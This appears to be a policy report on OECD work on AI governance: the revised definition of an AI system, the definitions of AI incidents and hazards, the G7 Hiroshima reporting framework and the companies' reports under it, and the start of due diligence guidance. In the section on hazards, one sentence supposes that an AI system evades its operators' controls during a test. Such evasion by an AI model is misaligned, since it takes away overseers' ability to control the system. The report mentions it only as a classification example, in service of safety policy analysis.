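In a published explanation, the OECD gave a reason for each edit. An objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly into the system, and implicit when it follows from rules that somebody wrote or when the system learns it. For example, a self-driving car may be programmed to obey traffic rules without any representation of their purpose, protecting lives. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training.

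This is probably the most important edit for AI safety. A common fear about advanced AI is that a system will pursue aims its developers never chose. Under the 2019 wording, a company could have tried to argue that such a system had no "human-defined" objectives and so was not an AI system.

In the OECD's account, a system "infers" when it computes an output by passing an input through one or more models and algorithms. An image-recognition network does this when it turns the pixels of a photograph into a label for the object shown. The input can consist of rules as well as data, and it can come from people or machines.

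The remaining edits were clarifications. The OECD considered "content" to be technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, but added the word to make clear that the Recommendation covered generative AI. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, and because other international texts used "physical". "Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. The OECD also dropped "designed to operate with varying levels" of autonomy because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time.

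### The window in autumn 2023

OECD governments agreed to update the definition urgently rather than wait for the 2024 revision. The Working Party and the Digital Policy Committee approved the draft in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The OECD describes this as using "a window of opportunity".

The OECD updated its definition while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, a binding law on AI for the whole European market. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, had not agreed on a final text, and another round of talks was due on 6 December. The OECD wanted its definition to match the laws and policies under discussion, particularly in the EU and Japan. It also said the update would reinforce its "foundational position" in AI governance. If the EU had settled on different wording, other countries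 might have started copying the EU instead.

The EU and the OECD influenced each other's definitions. In March 2023 the European Parliament's negotiators agreed on a definition that already included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", according to *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The OECD adopted both phrases eight months later. The member governments' negotiating text of December 2022 described systems that "infer" how to achieve objectives and produce "content". The OECD's definition thus combined wording from both sides of the EU negotiation, which probably made it easier for each side to accept, since neither had to adopt the other's text. Most EU governments also belong to the OECD and had agreed to its version.

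Two days after the Council's decision, IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) cited a press report that the new wording would form the basis of the definition in the AI Act, which it did. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, calls for a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, to give legal certainty and help other countries converge on the same terms.

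The committee could move quickly partly because a definition imposes no duties by itself. Delegates who would have resisted new obligations on companies had less reason to resist a more accurate description of those companies' products, even though legislators elsewhere would soon attach obligations to the definition.

### How the wording differs in law

The main texts that use the OECD's definition are close but not identical:

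| Text | Objectives | Does it use "infers"? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2023 wording | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Varies between systems |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | The system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Varies between systems |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | Human-defined | Only in a later clause on "model inference" | No wording |
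| Risk guide of the US standards agency NIST, 2023 | A given set of objectives | No | Designed to operate with varying levels |

The Council of Europe treaty's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's almost word for word. The treaty uses "may" instead of the OECD's "can" to describe how outputs influence an environment, but this difference is unlikely to decide a case.

The EU made a more important change by moving autonomy into the main test. The OECD text mentions autonomy in a second sentence describing how systems differ, whereas under the AI Act a system must be designed to operate with some autonomy to count as an AI system. The EU also kept the phrase "varying levels", which the OECD had just removed as misleading. The Act's preamble reduces the risk of confusion by defining autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which most automated software could satisfy.

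It is harder to determine what "infers" excludes. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describe the definition as decisive for the scope of the Act, including its bans on certain practices. The definition and the bans both took effect on 2 February 2025. The guidelines exclude some systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. Logistic regression is a standard statistical technique that can, for example, estimate the probability that a borrower will default.

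*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) examines what follows if the Commission's guidelines exclude systems based on regression. Under that reading, a system might fall outside the Act if its designers fix its whole structure in advance and the data only set the numbers within it. A bank's regression-based credit-scoring tool could fall outside the Act, while a neural network doing the same job would not. Yet regression also computes an output by passing an input through a model, which is all the OECD's explanation seems to require. Two officials could therefore use the same word but disagree about whether it applies to a particular product. The guidelines do not settle the matter because they are not legally binding. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, a paper from CEDPO, a European association of data protection bodies, notes that the EU's Court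 of Justice has the final say.

Copying caused a different problem in the United States, where Congress put the OECD's wording into a statute that the OECD could not later update. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces the main American definitions of AI to their origins. An older one comes from a 2018 defence law, whose five-part description includes systems designed to "think or act like a human". The National AI Initiative Act and NIST's risk guide built on the OECD's 2019 text instead. Many executive orders under both Biden and Trump have used the Initiative Act's definition, so the OECD's influence has survived a change of president. But Congress copied the phrase "human-defined objectives" before the OECD revised the definition. Colorado's legislature wrote its AI law in 2024 and could use the newer version.

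Some legislators can define the systems they regulate without the OECD's approach. Adams and colleagues explain that the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019, would cover "automated decision systems" according to the decisions they affect, whatever technology they use. Its definition needed no update when ChatGPT appeared. However, a rule based on decisions about people may not suit dangers that come from what a system can do, such as helping someone build a weapon.

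The OECD Recommendation defines an AI system but not an AI model, the trained component inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviews more than 80 policy and technical documents alongside the academic literature and finds that most regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's work and inherit its ambiguities. Across these sources, it counts 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models.

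The distinction between an AI model and an AI system matters when a law gives different duties to the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it. Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In their example, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, the regulator objected to how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train the model, but the remedies applied to the service. The data could have remained embedded in the model when the service returned.

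### What counts as an AI incident

Governments face a similar problem when they try to learn from AI failures. If one country counts only physical injuries and another includes discrimination, their totals are not comparable. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) offers common terms. One expert group reviewed early versions in workshops between July and October 2022, and a new group on AI incidents discussed the text at six meetings between March 2023 and February 2024. The process took nearly two years, much longer than the final approval of the new definition of an AI system, and no pending law depended on it.

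An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm must fall into at least one of these groups:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

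An AI hazard is an event that could "plausibly" lead to such harm but has not done so. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD also uses "disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its ability to cope.

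The hazard category makes the scheme relevant to AI-safety policy. Many of the severe harms that people fear from advanced AI have not happened, so a register of injuries would contain little about them. For example, a system that evaded its operators' controls during a test could be recorded as a hazard even if nobody was hurt. The definition's weakness is the word "plausibly", because experts who disagree about the risks of advanced AI will also disagree about which events could plausibly lead to harm.

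### The incidents monitor

The OECD applies these terms in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database originally called the AI Incidents Monitor. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the process. The monitor finds cases in news coverage in real time, using reputable outlets chosen by web traffic ranking, and records details such as the country, industry, type of harm and people affected.

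This method is cheap and does not depend on companies disclosing their own incidents. But the monitor misses events that no journalist has heard about, such as a failure inside a laboratory or a near miss that a company does not disclose. Choosing outlets by traffic probably also favours large countries and widely read languages. A rising count could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people use it, or that editors have become more interested in the subject.

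Perset and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem and planned to let people submit incidents directly, which they said would make the data "more reflective of real-world patterns". The AI Incidents Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, already took submissions and had people review them before inclusion, and the OECD saw this process as a model.

### The common reporting framework

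Open submissions need a standard form. To design one, OECD staff compared the monitor, the AI Incidents Database, an OECD portal on product recalls and the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. They found 88 possible criteria and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the staff included the other 19 to fill gaps.

The criteria cover the event and its harm, the people and industries affected, the training data and model, and the system's task and level of autonomy. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A valid report can therefore omit the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that made it. This helps members of the public who know only some of the details, but a regulator would struggle to investigate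 such a report. Perset and colleagues expected that some authorities would make more fields mandatory.

Advocates of AI safety gained access as contributors to the report. Contributors included people from the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and Pour Demain, non-profits that work on AI risks, as well as from IBM and Microsoft. Officials from the European Commission, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute co-chaired the expert group with Marko Grobelnik, who had served in the 2018–19 group. The Working Party discussed the report in June 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that co-operates with the OECD, approved it in December 2024, and the OECD published it in early 2025.

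The framework is guidance, so countries have no formal procedure for signing up to it. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it and said it should complement existing schemes. They planned to use it most directly in the OECD's own monitor, for both open submissions and cases taken from the news. They also wanted to examine how it fitted with the reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct, under which companies describe their safety practices.

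The EU has separate rules on serious incidents. The AI Act became law before the OECD published its framework and does not refer to it, so any connection has to come through the forms and guidance that the Commission issues. The EU and OECD definitions of a serious incident overlap heavily, but this is weak evidence of OECD influence because the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already used the phrase "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure before the OECD's experts started work.

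The OECD's definition includes serious breaches of labour and intellectual property law, which the EU's definition does not mention separately. The EU's definition covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if it is not serious. It also requires that harm has occurred, so an OECD hazard would not usually count as a serious incident under the Act. The 2021 proposal had included events that "might have led" to harm, but the legislators removed those words.

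### A worked case: AlienChat

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with an easy case, a costly scam involving a fake Brad Pitt. Someone used AI to deceive a victim, so the form would record intentional misuse and economic harm. AlienChat, a Chinese application that Sun and colleagues discussed in March 2026, is a better test. A court convicted its developers of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that other components of the system had elicited the output.

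A researcher submitting the case could complete the main fields as follows:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title (mandatory) | Obscene material generated by AlienChat |
| Description (mandatory) | An AI application produced obscene material, and a court convicted its developers |
| Connection to the AI system (mandatory) | Direct cause; failure to comply with legal frameworks |
| Submitter (mandatory) | Researcher with partial knowledge of the case |
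| Supporting material (mandatory) | The judgment or published accounts of it |
| Severity (mandatory) | Disputed: "incident" or "other" |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Disputed: "public interest" or "other" |
| Country | China |
| Name of the system | AlienChat |
| Linked to the AI model | Not selected, following the court's finding |
| Task of the system | Content generation |

Most entries on the form are straightforward, but those for severity and harm depend on whether the event was an AI incident. The account shows no injury, damage to infrastructure or breach of laws protecting the rights that the OECD lists. That leaves harm to "communities". A Chinese official might consider obscene material an obvious example, while an official in a country with looser obscenity laws might see no incident. The form cannot settle that disagreement, but it would make their reasons easier to compare.

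Leaving the field on the AI model blank follows the court's finding, but a safety researcher might still want to know why the model could produce the material when other components prompted it. Sun and colleagues' distinction would help her describe where the failure occurred, though it would not settle whom a court should blame.

### Whether shared terms lead to rules

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues that common definitions will let governments track types of incidents and then write better regulations. Perset and colleagues add that governments should agree on a format early, because aligning separate national schemes later would be slow and expensive. In its *OECD incident report* (2024), the British trade association techUK welcomed the incident definitions as a way for companies and regulators to use the same terms.

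Experience in other fields gives the argument some support. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) examines efforts to make rules and technical systems compatible in nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the web. One of its four main lessons is to establish definitions and measurements early. It also cites a finding that American states' executive orders on AI do not define AI consistently, so the OECD definition has not been enough to prevent confusion.

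The objection to shared definitions is that governments can agree on them instead of making rules. A government can support a database, attend the expert meetings and say that it is acting on AI incidents without requiring any company to disclose one. The OECD's form has no reporting deadline and no penalty for failing to report, and the framework gives no specific guidance on preventing or correcting failures. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a fuller system for the United States that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Heather Frase also contributed to the OECD framework, so at least one of its contributors saw common criteria as compatible with mandatory reporting.

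Shared definitions also leave much of the policy unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that researchers broadly support incident reporting, but that proposals differ and sometimes conflict in their designs and goals. Two systems could both use the OECD's definition of an incident, for example, but one might promise confidentiality to help engineers learn from mistakes, while the other might name companies to hold them responsible.

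The history of the two definitions suggests that shared terms help most when a legislature is already writing a law. The EU had proposed its AI Act more than two years before the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and would almost certainly have passed some version without the revision. The OECD supplied wording that negotiators could use immediately. The incident framework has had no similar opportunity, because the EU had already settled its own definition of a serious incident when the framework appeared. The claim that the voluntary framework substitutes for compulsory reporting is also unproven. To support it, critics would need to identify a government that dropped or delayed compulsory reporting because the framework existed.

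## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

The OECD's reporting scheme for organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI began with a request from the G7, unlike its incident framework, which no government was waiting to use when it was published. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023 in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, and the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to monitor how companies applied the code. By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations under the scheme.

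### From Hiroshima to the OECD

The G7's digital ministers adopted the results of the Hiroshima Process in December 2023, and the leaders then endorsed them. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes the two main texts. The guiding principles are for everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems, helping people recognise AI-generated content and contributing to technical standards.

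As G7 president in 2024, Italy made adoption of the code one of its priorities. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March, ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring the code with the OECD's help. A G7 working group then called on the OECD to design these monitoring methods, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). G7 leaders repeated the commitment in their Apulia summit communiqué.

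The G7 has no permanent staff and its presidency changes every year, so a project can easily lapse when the next host has other interests. Handing the work to the OECD gave the project a staff and a website that would remain in place under the Canadian and French presidencies.

OECD officials drafted a questionnaire with experts from companies, universities, research institutes and civil society in G7 countries. Seventeen organisations joined a task force that advised on it. Organisations commented on the draft during a pilot in the summer of 2024, and ministers discussed the findings in Cernobbio on 15 October. The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025, less than eleven months after Trento, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris.

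The work went quickly partly because nobody had to negotiate a new OECD legal instrument. The G7 had already agreed on the code, and the OECD only had to build questions around it. The OECD noted in its report on the pilot that the report's positions did not necessarily reflect the official views of its members. This route avoids a veto in the Council, but the members have made no joint commitment to the code comparable to their commitment to the AI Principles. Many governments have given looser support through the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, which has grown to 57 countries and one region.

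Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that committed at the launch to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese. All 13 did report, although Amazon's report appeared more than six months after the April deadline. The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May 2025, two years after the Hiroshima summit.

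### What companies answer and what the OECD checks

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, contained 39 questions in seven sections. Each section corresponded to particular actions in the code:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- public reporting on advanced AI systems
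- governance inside the organisation and handling of incidents
- ways of recognising AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- benefits for people and the world

Several questions directly concerned severe harm. Companies had to explain how they defined "unreasonable" risks, how they tested whether a system was fit to leave development, and how they protected unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also had to say whether they had a programme to detect threats from their own staff. Other questions covered digital literacy and the UN's development goals. All but one of the questions took free-text answers of any length, and each organisation decided whether to describe a single model or its general practice.

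Almost any organisation that works with AI can take part if it is in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. The OECD's definition of an "advanced" AI system for this purpose is close to its ordinary definition of an AI system, so it excludes very little. The location requirement excludes companies based in China. Bogen and colleagues also found 13 countries in the Friends Group, among them Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, whose organisations could not report even though their governments supported the process. Three of the 13 are EU members, and the EU's adherence to the Recommendation may make their companies eligible.

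According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible place, has answered every question, and has provided working links. It does not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. The organisation attests that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may ask for supporting material that it does not publish, but it does not routinely audit submissions.

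An organisation that commits to the code and completes the form gets its name and logo on an OECD web page under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, though a busy customer could mistake it for either.

A company that never reports faces no consequences, but a listed company can lose its listing if it fails to report for more than a year, ignores a request for more information, supplies inaccurate information or acts contrary to its report. The Secretariat does not verify the substance of reports, so it would probably depend on a journalist, regulator or former employee to discover inaccuracies or conduct that contradicts a report. The rules require a new report at least every 12 months, but the OECD (2026) only invited organisations to update their reports annually when it announced the second version.

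### Two answers to the same question

The first question in the 2025 questionnaire was how an organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic both build some of the world's most capable models and submitted their answers on the same day, 15 April 2025, so their reports should be among the easiest to compare.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that sorts models by capability. Under the framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated "High" or further develops one rated "Critical". The company also distinguishes between risks it accepts, risks that need mitigation and risks it will not accept. It lists eight areas of concern, ranging from help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks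 to privacy, bias and weak human oversight.

The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence that refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its website. Most of Anthropic's other answers do the same.

A reader who relied on the form alone would learn that OpenAI had thresholds for dangerous capabilities but would learn nothing about Anthropic's. Anthropic also had a policy on severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it mentions later in the report. The difference between the answers therefore reflects how the companies chose to fill in the form and is a poor guide to which was more careful. OpenAI's answer is also incomplete, because it explains the levels but does not say which models had reached them.

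Links also make it difficult to follow a company over time. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has changed since April 2025. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page now mentions a document that the company uses to comply with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that California enacted later that year. Someone who follows the links in the old answer today reads newer policies than the ones Anthropic was reporting on.

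The companies did both answer "yes" when asked in that section whether they used incident reports to help identify risks. This was the form's only yes-or-no question, and the answers are easy to compare but reveal little.

### What researchers found in the first reports

OECD staff published their own analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) compared the organisations' practices with the code. Announcing the paper, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It cited adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. The OECD had not verified the reports, so its statement relied on the companies' own accounts of these steps.

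Bogen and colleagues examined 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. In the reports, thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one concentrated more on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. According to the study's appendix, the reports ranged from nine pages, by a small German consultancy, to 60, by Microsoft. Anthropic's was ten pages and OpenAI's was 30.

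Most answers remained general and hard to verify. Organisations often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Many described testing programmes, but few supplied results such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not exactly what it did. They also noticed that the companies under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and sent readers to documents of their own choosing.

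The study's survey sample does not represent the industry, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and similar channels. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. There is little sign that these connections softened the study, since it criticises large companies' reports.

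Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese companies and four of them American. Their reasons for reporting varied, and some objected when the researchers proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Any voluntary scheme faces this difficulty, because comparable reports would reward the best companies but expose the others, which can stop taking part.

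### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. Respondents now begin by stating whether they develop models, build applications, deploy systems or do several of these. Each question lists the roles it applies to, so a small firm that uses somebody else's model no longer has to work out whether it should answer questions about training one.

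Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which published a guide for organisations preparing a report, explains that the seven sections are the same as before but some of the questions differ. The new form combines multiple-choice answers with written ones. Several additions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* concern severe risk and autonomous systems:

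- whether the organisation requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, for instance in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy
- how it decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable"
- who has authority to approve deployment, and what evidence they need
- whether a national AI safety or security institute took part in testing
- how it assesses the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, including risks from several agents interacting
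- what security measures it uses during tests, such as limits on internet access

These additions matter more for AI safety than the simpler layout. In 2025 a developer could describe its types of risk without mentioning dangerous capabilities. The new form has a box for them, which the developer must either tick or leave visibly empty. The question about unreasonable risk refers to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The OECD has thus carried a category from one voluntary scheme into another, and it could do so by revising a questionnaire, without amending a Recommendation.

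The new questions still leave room for evasion. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead. It could tick "internal red teaming" whether it has a permanent team of testers or ran a single afternoon exercise, although some of the written questions that follow should help readers tell which. The changed wording also makes it harder to compare a company's 2026 report with its first one.

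Several changes match what Bogen and colleagues recommended four months earlier, especially the separate roles and the mix of structured and open questions. The OECD attributes the revision to its pilot and stakeholder feedback, and may have reached the same conclusions independently. It did not adopt verification, and still states beside the published reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them.

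### Who reported and who stayed away

The first round produced 25 reports. The second had produced 35 by late November 2026, 31 of which the OECD published together on 2 October. Google's place in the second round is an inference from an entry for an unnamed American company, but the other names are clear:

| Participation | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Both rounds (16) | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
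| First round only (9) | ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake Research & Education Service |
| Second round only (19) | Artefact, By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, SUHUL, Ubie, Zaion |

Meta, xAI, Apple, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral did not report in either round, though a South Korean preparatory school reported on its AI practices in both. Meta and xAI both train advanced general-purpose models, and the scheme began as a way to monitor the developers of advanced AI, so the companies' absences matter more than the rise from 25 reports to 35.

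Only one of the 19 newcomers, the Canadian company Cohere, is well known for developing large models. Most of the others apply AI in a particular business. RATP, for example, runs public transport in Paris. The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract smaller firms and deployers. But a growing number of reporting organizations could give the impression that oversight of the most capable systems is improving, when the same few developers are reporting as before.

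Support from a host government seems to increase participation. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in the second, after France had taken over the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. Japan, which started the process and still promotes it, supplied nine reports in the first round and eight in the second. Holding the presidency is not enough, since Italy's presidency commissioned the framework and no Italian organisation has reported.

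Pledges were a less reliable guide to who would report in the second round. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete the new form. Only about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's list by late November. Those without one included Mistral, Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks. Some may still report, because the OECD accepts submissions at any time, but submissions after 1 September missed the cut-off for its next analysis.

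Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped create the framework had submitted a report in the first round.

### Whether voluntary reporting changes companies

Supporters of the framework argue that filling in the form is useful in itself. A company has to find out who is responsible for each risk and gather policies from different departments, so it notices where it has none. Legal, security and research teams start to use the same terms. Once reports are public, other companies can copy good practices, and business customers can ask why a supplier does less than its competitors. Governments also learn what is normal in the industry, which helps them write rules that companies can follow.

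Some evidence supports this. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations took part in a second round, though no law required it. Bogen and colleagues heard that the process helped participants find gaps and agree on responsibilities. The framework has become part of the OECD's regular work. The OECD invites organisations to report each year, periodically analyses the results and has revised the form. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI have listed wider participation in the framework among their OECD-supported projects.

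However, much of the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part and have reason to praise the exercise. The Brookings survey included a question on whether completing the form had encouraged changes to internal policy, but the published findings omit how many respondents answered yes. Companies may also be reporting practices they already had. Anthropic's 2025 report, which mainly linked to existing web pages, is consistent with that explanation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's doubts about whether high compliance shows that a treaty changed behaviour apply here too.

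Critics' more serious worry is that a company can write a flattering account of itself and publish it under the OECD's name. The OECD's disclaimers protect the organisation legally but do not stop a sales team from mentioning the listing. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that observers and participants may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise. A government under pressure to regulate could also point to the reports as proof that companies were already being open.

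Still, an unverified public statement is better than none. OpenAI has stated on an intergovernmental website that a model rated "Critical" needs sufficient safeguards before further development. A journalist or former employee who learned that the company had ignored this rule could quote that statement, and the OECD would have grounds for delisting. This only works if the statement is precise, so vague answers are a bigger problem for accountability than the lack of an audit.

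Researchers could test the supporters' claim by studying the 16 organisations with two reports. They could look for practices that appear in the second report but not the first, then check company records or interview staff to find out when and why those practices began. Comparing these organisations with similar companies that never reported would help separate the effect of the form from general changes in the industry. On present evidence, the framework has given companies a common list of subjects to address, but nobody has shown that it made their systems safer.

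### Links to law and public purchasing

A report would matter more if a law required it or a government took it into account when buying AI. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues were still urging governments in the Friends Group to treat a meaningful report as a point in a supplier's favour, which suggests that few, if any, were doing so. They suggested the same to large companies that buy AI and to funders.

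So far, the clearest references are from the framework to other rules. Version 2.0 lets companies indicate that they use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Council of Europe's AI treaty or the OECD's guidance on due diligence. This may save work for a company that has already prepared documents for one of them. But the OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company cannot rely on its report alone to satisfy a regulator.

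Anthropic's website also separates legal compliance from voluntary commitments. It names one document as the company's means of complying with California's SB 53, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further than the law. It lists the G7 code among the company's related commitments. The voluntary work may well have made the legal document easier to write, but the California law created a duty that the G7 code did not.

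Public purchasing could be an easier next step than legislation, since a ministry can often change its tender documents without a vote in parliament. But if the ministry gave credit for any completed report, Anthropic's ten pages of links and Microsoft's 60 pages would earn the same, and a supplier would have no reason to write more than the minimum. The ministry would therefore need to choose the few answers that mattered for its purchase, and then find somebody to check them.

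## Due diligence guidance for companies that build or use AI

Outsiders have no formal procedure for challenging the reports that companies publish under the G7 code. But under the OECD's older standards on business conduct, they have been able since 2000 to take complaints about multinational companies to government offices called National Contact Points. In January 2026 two OECD committees approved guidance that applies those standards to companies that supply, build or use AI. The guidance covers due diligence, which here means looking for harm that a business causes or might cause, acting on it, and reporting what the company did.

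### The Guidelines and the National Contact Points

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, employment, the environment, bribery and consumer protection. Governments first adopted them in June 1976. The Guidelines are not legally binding on companies, but a binding OECD Council Decision requires each government that adheres to them to set up a National Contact Point. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), 52 countries have one.

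Governments built the system in stages. The contact points were set up in 1984 to promote the Guidelines and began handling complaints in 2000. A chapter on human rights followed in 2011. The 2023 revision called on companies to carry out due diligence on harm connected with science, technology and innovation, which gave AI a clear place in the Guidelines before anyone had finished guidance on it. Civil society groups had pressed for this. OECD Watch, a network that follows complaints under the Guidelines, recalls in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that its members "fought hard" for new expectations on technology.

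### From filing to final statement

Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can file a complaint about a company that operates in or from an adhering country. According to the website Accountability Console, complainants cannot be anonymous but can ask the contact point to keep their identity confidential. OECD Watch's *NCP complaint template* advises them to explain how the company is linked to the harm and why any court case on the same matter should not prevent the contact point from taking the complaint.

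The procedure has five steps:

1. If the complaint concerns several adhering countries, their contact points agree on which of them will lead.
2. The lead contact point makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination.
3. If it accepts the case, it offers its "good offices", usually mediation, to help the two sides reach an agreement.
4. It publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations and a determination, meaning a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines.
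5. It later follows up on whether the company carried out the agreement or recommendations.

The process should take 12 to 14 months, but cases that contact points concluded in 2025 took 29 months on average, down from 35 the year before.

Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record. They closed 56 cases that year, 26 of which they had turned down at the initial assessment. They had accepted 86 per cent of the closed cases from non-governmental organisations but only 39 per cent of those from individuals.

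Of the 30 cases that went further, seven ended in agreement. The OECD reports that a quarter of mediated cases led to agreement, which would be about three, so the two sides may have settled some of the seven without formal mediation. The most common reason for not reaching agreement was that the company declined to take part. Contact points issued determinations in seven cases, all against the company.

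Follow-up is the weakest step. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 were due for follow-up, but contact points reported following up on only six cases in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of those six cases and none in another two. The contact point drew no conclusion in the remaining two.

### How the OECD drafted the AI guidance

Work on the guidance began well before it had a formal mandate. In November 2022, the Working Party on AI Governance and its counterpart for responsible business conduct discussed a draft paper on the companies and issues involved. After the May 2024 revision of the AI Principles, ministers instructed the Digital Policy Committee to develop "further practical guidance" on carrying out the principles.

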